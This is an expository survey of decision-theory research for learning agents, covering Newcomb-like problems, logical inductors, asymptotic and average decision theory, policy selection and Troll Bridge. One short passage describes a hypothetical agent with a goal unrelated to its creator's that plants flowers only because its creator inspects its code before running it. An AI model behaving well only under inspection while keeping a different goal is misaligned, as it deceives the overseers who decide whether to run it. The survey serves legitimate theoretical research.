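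A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. In this problem, only "always take both boxes" qualifies, and it earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's policy converges, its Q-values become accurate, and it ends up taking only the actions with the highest Q-values, then the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. Standard Q-value updates meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent explores every action infinitely often, and the learning rates are suitable.

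One-boxing satisfies Taylor's local optimality, which looks much like this condition. But her agent also acts inside the predictor's simulation and gives that occurrence its own weight, while a Q-learner acts only in the real choice. The prediction depends directly on the Q-learner's policy, so no action's Q-value gets credit for filling the box.

If the agent stops exploring, its Q-values need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The policy it converges to then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition because it takes only one action in each state. So the agent may settle on one-boxing, but it may also settle on the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. Enough exploration to rule out the $5 would also prevent this kind of learner from settling on one-boxing.

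All this depends on the predictor seeing the agent's policy rather than its act. Philosophers usually assume that the predictor foresees the act with some fixed accuracy, however the agent chose it. Bell and colleagues note that this version is the kind of ordinary decision process reinforcement learning was designed for, so a standard learner would learn to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. They consider their own version more realistic for software, which can randomise well enough to hide its next action even from someone who has read its code and knows the probabilities.

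### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the probabilities in the traveller's policy but not which city the traveller will pick. In an asymmetric version, dying in Aleppo is worth 5. In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise.

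| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always two boxes | always one box |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability 1/2 | the same |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | the same |
| Coordination game | always *a*; always *b*; *a* with probability 1/3 | always *a* |

If the environment responds continuously to the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but the agent may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy agent chooses one city with probability close to 1 at each step, so it can't converge to an even split.

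In the asymmetric version, softmax agents reliably learned the right mix when their temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues set the temperature after n rounds to 1/nᵅ, so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α they tested, except between 0.5 and 0.55, where they ran 510,000 for each value because the success-rate curve bends sharply at 0.5. A run counted as a success if the Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. That Q-value would be about 6.7 under the best policy and 5 for an agent that always fled.

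Slow cooling doesn't always make an agent's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. When a softmax agent gets close to that policy, its Q-values push it away again. Bell and colleagues prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

Rock-paper-scissors can have the same effect if a loss is penalised far more than a win is rewarded. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs with ε = 0.01, ε-greedy agents kept switching the move they favoured, in cycles that grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent ever settles in this game.

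The share of time that the agent spends on each action may settle even if its policy never does. For problems with a single state and exploration that dies out, Bell and colleagues show that if several actions keep a positive share, always taking any one of them must earn the same reward. For each of these actions, some other action must also do at least as well while the agent is taking it, or the agent would never switch. Death in Damascus meets both conditions, because always choosing either city earns 0, and the other city then pays 10.

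### Trying out policies instead of actions

A learner can also assign values to whole policies. In the Newcomb problem above, a policy with p = 0.5 earns 7.5 on average and one with p = 0.6 earns 8, so a learner that compares these averages moves towards always taking one box. The predictor sees each policy the agent explores. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy that EDT favours among those they consider. They studied Q-learners anyway, because those methods are much better developed and most real environments respond mainly to actions.

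Research on performative reinforcement learning has since addressed the same choice, mostly without reference to Newcomb's problem. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is very close to strong ratifiability. Repeatedly retraining the agent on the environment its last policy produced leads to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough. In Newcomb's problem, the stable policy is to take both boxes.

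Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, estimates how the total reward changes once the environment has responded, and moves toward improvement. They prove that it gets close to the optimum in polynomial time. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that every state be visited frequently, and that the bonus for random behaviour be large compared with the environment's response. The last condition is restrictive because a predictor who fills a box according to the policy responds strongly to it.

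*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) does not require smoothness, but its goal is weaker. The agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. However abruptly the environment responds, a suitable learning rule approaches local stability, meaning that no small change of policy helps on average. Global stability also requires that no large change helps, and in some environments no random mixture of policies achieves it. Both definitions hold the environment fixed when they assess a change, so an agent that met either one would still take both boxes.

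The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues compares whole policies, taking into account the predictor's response to each. When the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But it starts out knowing the payoffs and the accuracy, so it has nothing to learn.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object to requiring randomisation at all. Learning algorithms that randomise usually aim to minimise regret, the difference between the reward the best action would have given and the reward the agent received. Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability p, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and action 2 gives p/4 more. The agent's expected reward rises with p, from 1/4 to 3/4. Its expected regret is p × p/4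 = p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. Minimising regret therefore minimises reward in this example, because lowering p narrows the gap between the two actions' rewards but also lowers both rewards.

Their alternative uses hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, so one that has lost its money can eventually bid again. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent may keep rejecting it only if tests keep showing that it falls short. "Take the 10 and expect a payoff of 1" always delivers what it promises, so the agent can't keep taking the 5. The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor foresees its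 choices and "take both boxes and expect the million" therefore fails whenever the agent tests it. Oesterheld and colleagues thus need neither random choice nor rewards for untaken actions, but their agent can discover that a promise is false only by acting on it, which may be fatal.

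## 2017: averaging over a sequence of decision problems

A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent that relies on one may get any single decision wrong. At most, we can require it to do well over an infinite sequence of decisions. Garrabrant's agents already faced such a sequence, but each day they compared only the payoffs they expected that day. Two theories from 2016 and 2017 concern how well strategies perform in the limit. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for each problem in the sequence.

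The problems need not follow one another in time. Problem n might be a game that depends on the nth digit of π. An agent that plays only one of these games can still ask how a strategy would do across all of them.

### Optimism about the whole problem

Researchers working with logical inductors developed asymptotic decision theory (ADT) in late 2016. Its main tool is the embedder, a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff the strategy would earn. Each embedder is a complete hypothesis about the decision problem. It may use random numbers and may put the strategy in several places, such as the agent's own position and a predictor's model of the agent.

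Embedders avoid the problem of void bets, because an embedder's output for "always take the $10" is a mathematical fact that one can compute even if the agent takes the $5. Traders who misprice it eventually lose money, so the agent doesn't need to explore.

Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) separates the theory into two parts. One part takes an embedder as given and copies whichever strategy has the highest expected payoff in it. The other part picks the embedder from a finite list. In each round it works as follows:

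1. For each embedder, the inductor estimates the payoff that the embedder returns for the ADT agent itself. If this differs from the payoff the agent expects in reality by more than a small tolerance, the embedder drops out for that round. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, the inductor estimates what the best strategy would earn.
3. The agent adopts the embedder that promises the most and follows its best strategy.

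Suppose an agent that has always taken the $5 has three embedders for the five-and-ten problem:

| Embedder | Payoff for the $5 bill | Payoff for the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 5 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | 5 | 0 |
| Inflated | 20 | 25 |

The inflated embedder predicts the highest payoff but fails the test, because its predictions are $15 too high whatever the agent does. The other two fit the agent's experience so far. Of these, the face-value embedder predicts the higher payoff, so the agent takes the $10, and from then on the pessimistic one fails too. A spurious belief that the $10 is worthless can't keep this agent taking the $5, because the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its experience.

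According to Demski, ADT's main success is on "agent simulates predictor", a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. In one version, the agent gets $1,000 if it chooses action 2, plus $1,000,000 times the probability that its own inductor gave to action 1. As in Garrabrant's example, an agent that learns by exploring ends up with the smaller prize, here about $1,000. The true embedder uses each strategy both as the agent that chooses and as the agent whose choice the inductor predicts. The payoff for "always choose 1" therefore approaches $1,000,000, since the inductor's probability for action 1 approaches 1, while the payoff for "always choose 2" approaches $1,000. An ADT agent that settles on this embedder chooses action 1.

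The original optimality result required every strategy on the list to converge to fixed probabilities, and every embedder to converge to a single payoff when given such a strategy. Embedders also had to be continuous, meaning that they return nearly the same payoff for strategies that nearly always act alike. Together, these conditions excluded most games, even predicting a sequence of bits.

The proof also contained an error. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it makes the same choice as an opponent who uses the same probabilities but draws separately. Always choosing the first option earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. The original theory divided probability among equally good strategies, so the agent chose each option half the time and earned only 0.5 on average.

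ADT's optimism also depends on the list of embedders being finite. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time. For each number k, there is an embedder on which the button gives k shocks and then a reward of 1 on every later press. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder that fits them all and on which the next press gives the reward, so the agent keeps pressing. With a finite list, the agent would eventually run out of such embedders, but only after receiving the shocks. If the button were lethal, optimism would be no safer than random exploration.

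One suggested remedy is to penalise complicated embedders. Another is to start with a short list and lengthen it slowly. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) considers the second and finds that the hardest part is making sure the true embedder passes the test. The tolerance has to shrink as the list grows, but the inductor's estimates may improve too slowly to keep up, perhaps more slowly than any computable rate.

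### Playing chicken against a copy

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that swerving is worth 0.8, going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves, and both get 0 if they crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* has an ADT agent play this game against another ADT agent, with three embedders on its list:

- **Copy** gives the strategy to both drivers.
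- **Spoofer** gives it to the first driver. The second is an ADT agent that knows which strategy it is facing.
- **Delusion** gives it to the first driver. The second is an ADT agent that believes it is facing another ADT agent.

When the input is the ADT agent itself, all three embedders describe the real game, so all three pass the test. But the payoffs available in them differ. An ADT agent that knows its opponent always goes straight will learn to swerve, so "always go straight" earns 1 in the spoofer. In the copy embedder, the best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, which earns 0.81. The agent therefore adopts the spoofer and goes straight. Its opponent does the same, and they crash because each acts as though it moved first and the other would adjust.

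Demski blamed the test for checking what the embedder returns for the ADT agent instead of what it returns for the strategy the agent ends up following. Checking the strategy would make the spoofer fail, because it returns 1 for always going straight, and an agent that does this in the real game gets 0. But Demski suspected that this change would turn ADT into something like the inductor-based agents it was meant to improve on.

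Whether ADT crashes depends on continuity. An ADT agent that always goes straight acts exactly like the strategy "always go straight", so a continuous spoofer has to return 1 for both. The agent actually gets 0, so the spoofer fails even the original test. A discontinuous spoofer can pass by returning 0 for the agent and 1 for the strategy. The crash is therefore a fair objection to a version of ADT that admits discontinuous embedders, which the original optimality result did not cover.

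However, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* found that removing the spoofer isn't enough. The agent can end up adopting the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. It swerves 90% of the time with the copy embedder, so it swerves 81% of the time overall. In the delusion embedder, going straight against an opponent that swerves this often is worth 0.81, slightly more than swerving. The best action in the copy embedder is also worth 0.81, so the agent has no reason to prefer either embedder. But its opponent is the same agent, so both adopt the delusion embedder at the same time and crash. Their average payoff is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

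The delusion embedder values going straight at 0.81, but when the agent goes straight because of that embedder, it gets 0. CDT would use the first figure and EDT the second. To fix this, the 2018 post adds a second test, which removes an embedder if the gap between the two figures, multiplied by the probability that the agent adopts that embedder, is too large. The test weights the gap by this probability because expectations conditional on a very unlikely choice are unreliable.

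If the true embedder passes both tests and the inductor's estimates are accurate on average, the agent provably does almost as well, per problem, as one that copies the best strategy in the true embedder. But Demski's suspicion seems to have been right. Suppose the list also contains an embedder that outputs the inductor's expected payoff for each action. This embedder always passes both tests, and in the predictor problem it assigns action 2 a value $1,000 higher than action 1. An agent that had been choosing action 1 would then switch to action 2 and lose the million.

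### Average decision theory

Garrabrant's second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) was that agents like these are not updateless about the results of computations. In the example, a predictor is much more powerful than the agent, except that the agent knows whether some bit b is 0 or 1 and the predictor doesn't. If b is 0, the agent chooses between 5 and 10. If b is 1, it gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b is 0. An agent that has already worked out that b is 0 gains nothing by taking the 5, so it takes the 10. The predictor expects this, so the agent doesn't get the large reward when b is 1.

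Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) asks whether an agent could overcome this obstacle if it had correct logical counterfactuals. Demski assumes a trusted formal system that proves what the agent would have earned with a different strategy. This assumption settles the five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't make the agent updateless. If the agent knows that a digit is even, a correct counterfactual still won't imply that paying someone $100 might make the digit odd.

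Demski's proposal is to judge strategies by their average payoff over many problems. Let Ūₙ(B) be the average payoff over the first n problems if the agent had followed strategy B in all of them. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a margin ε greater than zero. In problem n, it does the following:

1. It works out which strategy it used in problem n − 1. Call this X.
2. For every strategy B on the list, it computes Ūₙ₋₁(B).
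3. If some strategy's average is more than ε above X's, it switches to that strategy. Otherwise it keeps X.

Without the margin, an agent might switch forever between two strategies whose averages keep overtaking each other. The averages stop at problem n − 1 because the payoff in problem n usually depends on the choice the agent is making. If the earlier payoffs take too long to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of the averages, which have the same limits however slow the exact computation is.

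The method works for sequences that are tail-dependent. In such a sequence, if two strategies are identical from some point on and the average payoff of one approaches a limit, the average payoff of the other approaches the same limit. This is true, for example, if the payoff in each problem depends only on the agent's choice in that problem. The differences in early payoffs then add up to a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of problems. Choices in one problem can also affect payoffs in others, as long as the effect of early mistakes on the average payoff shrinks to zero.

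The theorem is as follows. Suppose that the sequence is tail-dependent and that, for each strategy B on the list, Ūₙ(B) approaches a limit L(B). Then the agent's own average payoff approaches a limit, and this limit is at least L(B) − ε for every B on the list. The proof has five steps:

1. Since the list is finite, there is a point after which every strategy's average stays within ε/2 of its limit.
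2. Suppose the agent switches from X to Y after that point. Y's average is then more than ε above X's. Y's limit is less than ε/2 below its average, and X's limit is less than ε/2 above its average, so L(Y) is greater than L(X).
3. Every later switch therefore leads to a strategy with a higher limit, and the agent never goes back to one it has left. With a finite list, the switching must stop. Call the last strategy Z.
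4. The agent acts exactly like Z from then on. By tail-dependence, its average payoff approaches L(Z).
5. If L(B) were greater than L(Z) + ε for some B, then B's average would eventually lead Z's by more than ε and the agent would switch again. So L(Z) is at least L(B) − ε.

(In Demski's shorter version of the proof, the agent never switches again once the averages have settled. In fact an agent that is using a poor strategy at that point may still switch a few times, but this doesn't affect the result.)

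ADT's original result covered only problems in which the best strategy keeps making the same move. This theorem also applies when the best action changes from one problem to the next, provided the average payoffs converge. Demski thought this kind of guarantee was about as good as one could hope for under logical uncertainty, and doubted that anyone could remove the margin ε or the restriction to finitely many strategies.

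The method can fail badly on sequences that aren't tail-dependent. Suppose problem 1 offers a free key, and every later problem offers a choice between $5 and a locked box containing $10. The strategy "take the key and always choose the box" averages close to $10 per problem. An agent that declined the key will still adopt this strategy, because it compares what each strategy would have earned from the beginning. In every later problem, it then chooses a box it can't open instead of taking the $5.

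### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

Counterfactual mugging ordinarily uses a coin toss. In the version with a logical coin, the predictor looks at the nth digit of π instead. If it is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid had the digit been even.

An agent that can compute the digit knows that it is even when the predictor asks for the money. ADT uses the inductor's best estimate of the payoff in the present problem, so it treats the digit as settled and refuses. Average decision theory compares how paying and refusing do over all the digits. The first ten digits after the decimal point are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Three are even and seven are odd, so an agent that always pays when asked earns

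(7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100) / 10 = $6,970

per problem. Refusing earns nothing. In the long run about half of the digits appear to be even, which gives paying an average of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that starts by refusing will therefore switch to paying, as long as ε is less than $4,950. It pays even when it has computed the digit and knows that this particular payment earns it nothing. (Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) reaches updateless behaviour by another route, having a briefly run inductor choose the policy.)

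In the comments on the average decision theory post, one reader suggested that averaging introduces artificial uncertainty about logical facts. Demski agreed, but added that the agent is pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it is facing, more than forgetting a particular fact such as the value of the digit. The agent is like Sleeping Beauty, who doesn't know which awakening she is in, except that it does know which problem it faces and ignores this when it compares strategies.

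### Which sequence?

Now suppose the sequence contains only the even digits. The predictor asks for $100 every time, so paying averages −$100 and refusing still averages $0. Average decision theory now recommends refusing. (With a margin of $200, an agent that started by paying would continue to pay, since refusing leads by only $100.) An agent asked for money on the 1,000th digit may be in exactly the same situation in both cases, which differ only in the other problems someone has listed alongside it.

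Demski compares the sequence to the prior in UDT, because it determines the range of possibilities that the agent prepares for. The proportions matter as well as the contents. If a fraction q of the digits are odd, paying averages

$10,000q − $100(1 − q),

which is positive when q is more than about 1%. So the agent should pay even if the sequence leaves out most of the odd digits, but not if it leaves out nearly all of them.

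The sequence is also a reference class, since it specifies which cases count as relevantly like the present one. The same disagreement arose over the stranded hitchhiker, where the value of paying depended on whether the average included those left in the desert. UDT has a natural candidate for its prior, which is what the agent believed before it observed anything. A digit of π has no comparable starting point, because its parity was fixed before the agent existed and nothing in mathematics determines which other digits belong in the same reference class.

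Demski looked for conditions under which an agent could do well on many sequences at once. This seems possible if no sequence is a subsequence of another, but the even digits are a subsequence of all the digits, and the two sequences call for opposite actions. Demski's rule of thumb was to choose the broader sequence when there is no information to the contrary, as one might choose a broad prior. A "universal problem sequence" would remove the need to choose, but Demski didn't expect anyone to find a good one. Demski allowed that an arbitrary sequence may seem worse than an arbitrary prior mainly because arbitrary priors are more familiar.

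Even with the right sequence, the agent needs counterfactuals that the method doesn't supply. An agent that has refused to pay in the first million problems has never received the $10,000, so its record contains only payoffs of zero and no evidence about paying. To calculate that paying would earn an average of $4,950 per problem, it must already know that the predictor would have foreseen and rewarded a strategy of paying. Demski assumes that a trusted formal system provides this knowledge. Learning it optimistically, as ADT learns its embedders, seemed unlikely to work because ADT doesn't learn the counterfactuals Demski wanted even when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

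## 2017 to 2024: exploring at an early stage of reasoning

Average decision theory makes an agent ignore which problem it faces. An agent can also go back to a stage of its reasoning when it really was ignorant. For example, a logical inductor's prices on day 20 are its beliefs before it did most of its thinking. From 2017 on, several researchers tried having the agent make part of its decision at an early stage like this.

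### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the version of Agent Simulates Predictor in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent has time to run its inductor to day n, but the weaker predictor can run it only to an earlier day, g(n). Suppose the predictor fills Newcomb's opaque box in proportion to the probability that the inductor gives to one-boxing on day g(n). If the agent settles on either choice, the predictor eventually predicts it correctly every time. But the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out how much is in the box before choosing, so it sees no reason to leave the other $1,000. The predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets about $1,000, which is less than it would have got if it had been unable to check.

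The agent learns the same lesson from random exploration, as it did in Garrabrant's example with the 5 and the 10. If the agent takes one box except on an unpredictable 1% of days, the predictor puts in $990,000 every day, and the agent records $990,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing.

Now suppose the agent uses the prices from an even earlier day, f(n), to decide whether to explore. The predictor can run the inductor past that day, so she knows when the agent is going to two-box as an experiment, and she leaves the box empty on those days. In the agent's record, two-boxing has now earned about $1,000 and one-boxing about $1,000,000, so the agent learns to one-box.

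Nisan Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) describes an agent of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the early stage, day f(n), the agent decides whether to explore. Its prices on that day can't predict the answer, but a predictor who runs the inductor for longer can.
2. Also at the early stage, it estimates the payoff conditional on each action. Exploration is still possible, so every action has a positive probability and the estimates are well defined.
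3. At the late stage, day n, it estimates the payoff of the action it now expects to take. For any action that the late stage has all but ruled out, it keeps the early estimate.
4. Unless it is exploring, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

The early estimates are good enough for Agent Simulates Predictor, but they leave out everything the agent has learned since. Late estimates can't replace them, because by then the agent has worked out whether it is exploring, and usually which action it will take. The other action then has a probability close to zero, so conditioning on it fails as before.

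Agents that search for proofs don't seem to have an equivalent method. In their version of the problem, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, to look for a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent has more time but lacks the extra axiom. It would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs aren't misleading. The discussion under Demski's post *Predictable Exploration* concludes that a proof length meeting both conditions is very unlikely to exist. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust a stronger proof system, so it probably does have a suitable stage.

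### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Early exploration makes the agent's experiments visible to the predictor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* has an example in which that isn't enough, the one with a bit b that the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. The predictor can work out what the agent would do for either value of b, including when it would explore. If A is the agent's choice of 5 or 10, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the payoff is

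(A + 100 × b × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1,000,

where Q is the predictor's probability. If she predicts perfectly, these are the payoffs of three policies:

| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Once an agent knows b, it always takes 10, because its present action can't earn it the bonus whatever the value of b. Before learning b, the same agent would choose to commit to taking 5 for both values of b. Garrabrant worried about this because it means the agent would want to replace its own decision theory.

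He thought such situations were common. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when they have a secret gives the secret away, so they may want to refuse at other times too, even if this harms them somewhat socially. An ordinary updateless agent can do this by using its prior to choose its policy. But a logical inductor changes its beliefs by computing as well as by observing, and nobody knew how to recover a usable prior from it.

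### Letting the early stage choose a policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has the early stage choose a rule for using what the late stage knows. A policy here is a program that takes the late stage's prices as input and returns an action. For problem n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs its inductor to the early stage, day f(n).
2. At the early stage, it estimates the payoff of each policy on a finite list.
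3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate or, occasionally, explores by selecting a policy at random. The early prices can't predict when it will explore.
4. It runs the inductor to the late stage, day n, and gives those prices to the selected policy, which returns the action.

Demski suggests f(n) = log n. With base-2 logarithms, the agent would use day-20 prices to choose its policy for problem 1,000,000. The early market may not trade sentences that mention so large a number, so it estimates how each policy does on an unspecified problem x with f(x) = f(n). The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, most estimates will be poor, and the highest will probably be an overestimate. If it grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting against the policies at the top, which corrects the prices.

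In Garrabrant's example, an agent that chooses its policy at an early stage, before it knows b, can choose "take 5 if b = 0, and 10 if b = 1". In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can choose to one-box, provided the predictor has time to reproduce the choice. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $10 because it sometimes explores a policy of doing so. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, it pays as long as it can't compute the digit at the early stage.

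Demski also considers an agent whose creator wanted flowers planted but gave it some unrelated goal. The creator read the agent's code and ran it only if it would predictably plant them. Planting flowers sets back the agent's own goal, but never existing would be worse. At an early stage of reasoning, when the agent doesn't know whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But if it starts with axioms about itself, or with sensory data, it may infer that it exists before it selects a policy, and then planting seems only to set back its goal.

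XOR blackmail tests for the opposite mistake, paying when it achieves nothing. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of forum posts about making updateless decision theory computable, describes a version in which a house has a 1% chance of termites, which cost $10,000 to remove. A near-perfect predictor sends the owner a letter saying that either the house has termites or the owner will send the predictor $100, but not both. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses 0.01 × $10,000 + 0.99 × $100 = $199 on average. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites, and loses $100 on average. Refusing is right, because paying doesn't affect the termites. Demski argues that policy selection learns to refuse, because the two policies are compared at the early stage, before any letter arrives.

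Demski was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that predictably cooperates gives its opponent a reason to defect, so *Predictable Exploration* recommends trying policies that respond to the opponent. Its example is NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to. Two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation. However, NicerBot's opponent does slightly better by cooperating a little less than NicerBot does. The simpler agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might hold out for an even more generous policy.

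### Troll Bridge

In one clear failure on Demski's list, an agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out expecting crossing to go badly crosses only when it explores, and each explosion confirms that expectation.

An agent that starts out confident also seems to end up refusing. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument, which Demski gives as a sketch, applies once n is large enough for the early prices to respect what the inductor has proved:

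1. Suppose the early stage has a proof of C.
2. It then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so it doesn't select a policy that crosses.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so C is true.
5. The agent can follow steps 1 to 4, so it can prove that if C is provable, then C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, it can prove C. From then on, it crosses only when exploring.

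As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent's own behaviour makes the sentence true. Making f grow more slowly only delays the failure, because the early stage eventually finds the proof as long as f keeps growing.

Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested in a comment checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money were determined to cross. Demski replied that the trader would lose its money at once if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, but that the proof might fail if prices only move quickly toward certainty. He agreed that someone should check more carefully.

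### What policy selection leaves open

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The early stage has to come after the agent's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it should be updateless about. A slower f makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. One commenter suggested looking for such problems at the very start. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise the problems or decide what to do about them.

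Another problem is that the agent can't revise its choice of policy by thinking longer. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls a decision theory inconsistent, in some sense, if it recommends switching to another one. A policy may often have no reason to switch to an equally fast one, since it could look up what the other would do and copy it. But that wouldn't let the agent keep thinking about which policy is best, and Demski didn't expect this approach to provide a way to do so.

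Demski also concluded that an agent reasoning about counterfactuals inside a decision problem can get something like an outsider's view of the problem by going back to an early stage, where it doesn't yet know what it will do. But each stage gives a different view, and on Demski's account none is the correct one.

### Hiding the action from the agent

Stiennon looked for a way to use what the agent has learned since the early stage, except for what it has learned about its own action. He illustrated the problem with a version of Agent Simulates Predictor that adds a reward for two-boxing, say $2,000,000, only when some fact X is true. The predictor and the late stage can work out whether X is true, but the early stage can't. The agent should take both boxes when X is true and one box when X is false.

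Suppose the agent normally does this, and today X is false. At the late stage, it correctly values one-boxing at $1,000,000. Its estimate for two-boxing has to come from the early stage, when it knows that it seldom two-boxes unless X is true. That estimate is therefore about $2,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The agent can't solve this by conditioning the early estimate on everything the late stage knows, because that includes the action. Stiennon therefore constructs a variable Y that is meant to be as informative as possible about X but reveals nothing about the action. The agent uses the early stage's expected payoff conditional on both the action and what the late stage has learned about Y. Stiennon compares this method to differential privacy, with the agent's action as the private fact. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a group while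 revealing very little about any one member.

He announced a theorem that such an agent does about as well as any agent that always takes the same action. He then posted a comment saying that the construction doesn't quite work, because it measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows the action, but the theorem needs Y to be informative about X by itself.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose X is true half the time and the agent breaks its usual rule equally rarely whether X is true or false. Let Y be whether the action fits the rule. Y alone gives no information about the action, and Y and the action together determine X, so Y gets a perfect score on Stiennon's original measure even though Y alone gives no information about X. On an ordinary day when X is false, the late stage knows that the action fits the rule. If the agent then supposes that it takes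 both boxes and that this fits the rule, it must conclude that X is true, so it again expects $2,001,000.

The second flaw Stiennon named is that the method depends heavily on which X the agent is given, and including plenty of information in X isn't enough.

### A test for counterfactuals

In July 2018, Stiennon published *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, which replaces the two stages of an inductor with something simpler. A prior stands in for the early stage, and an observation stands in for what the agent learns later. The agent doesn't choose its action directly. It states what it expects from each action, and the environment acts on those statements:

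1. The environment decides whether the agent will explore, which is unlikely, and produces an observation. In the most interesting cases, the agent can infer from the observation whether it will explore.
2. The agent receives the observation, a prior and a supply of random bits. For each action, it returns a probability distribution over payoffs.
3. If the agent isn't exploring, the environment selects the action whose distribution has the highest expected payoff. If the agent is exploring, the environment selects an exploratory action instead.
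4. The environment draws the payoff according to the rules of the particular problem.

The prior has to describe exploration, observations, actions and payoffs correctly, but the actions depend on how the agent uses the prior. Stiennon therefore requires the prior to be a fixed point, meaning that an agent given prior P must behave in a way that produces exactly the distribution P. The fixed point also determines how the environment breaks ties. There may be several fixed points, and an agent counts as doing well only if it does well at all of them.

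Stiennon judges an agent by its expected payoff and by whether the payoff distribution it gave for the action it took is close to the true one. He measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Accuracy alone wouldn't be a sufficient test, because only the distribution for the action taken is checked. An agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious counterfactual about the $10 would pass the accuracy test whenever it wasn't exploring.

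Suppose one of two envelopes contains $10 and the other $5, and an observation reveals both which is which and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on either action using its prior, but it averages only $7.50. An agent that updates on the observation knows where the $10 is. But if it also knows that it isn't exploring and which envelope it will take, the other choice has probability zero. A good agent would keep what it learned about the envelopes and forget what it learned about exploring.

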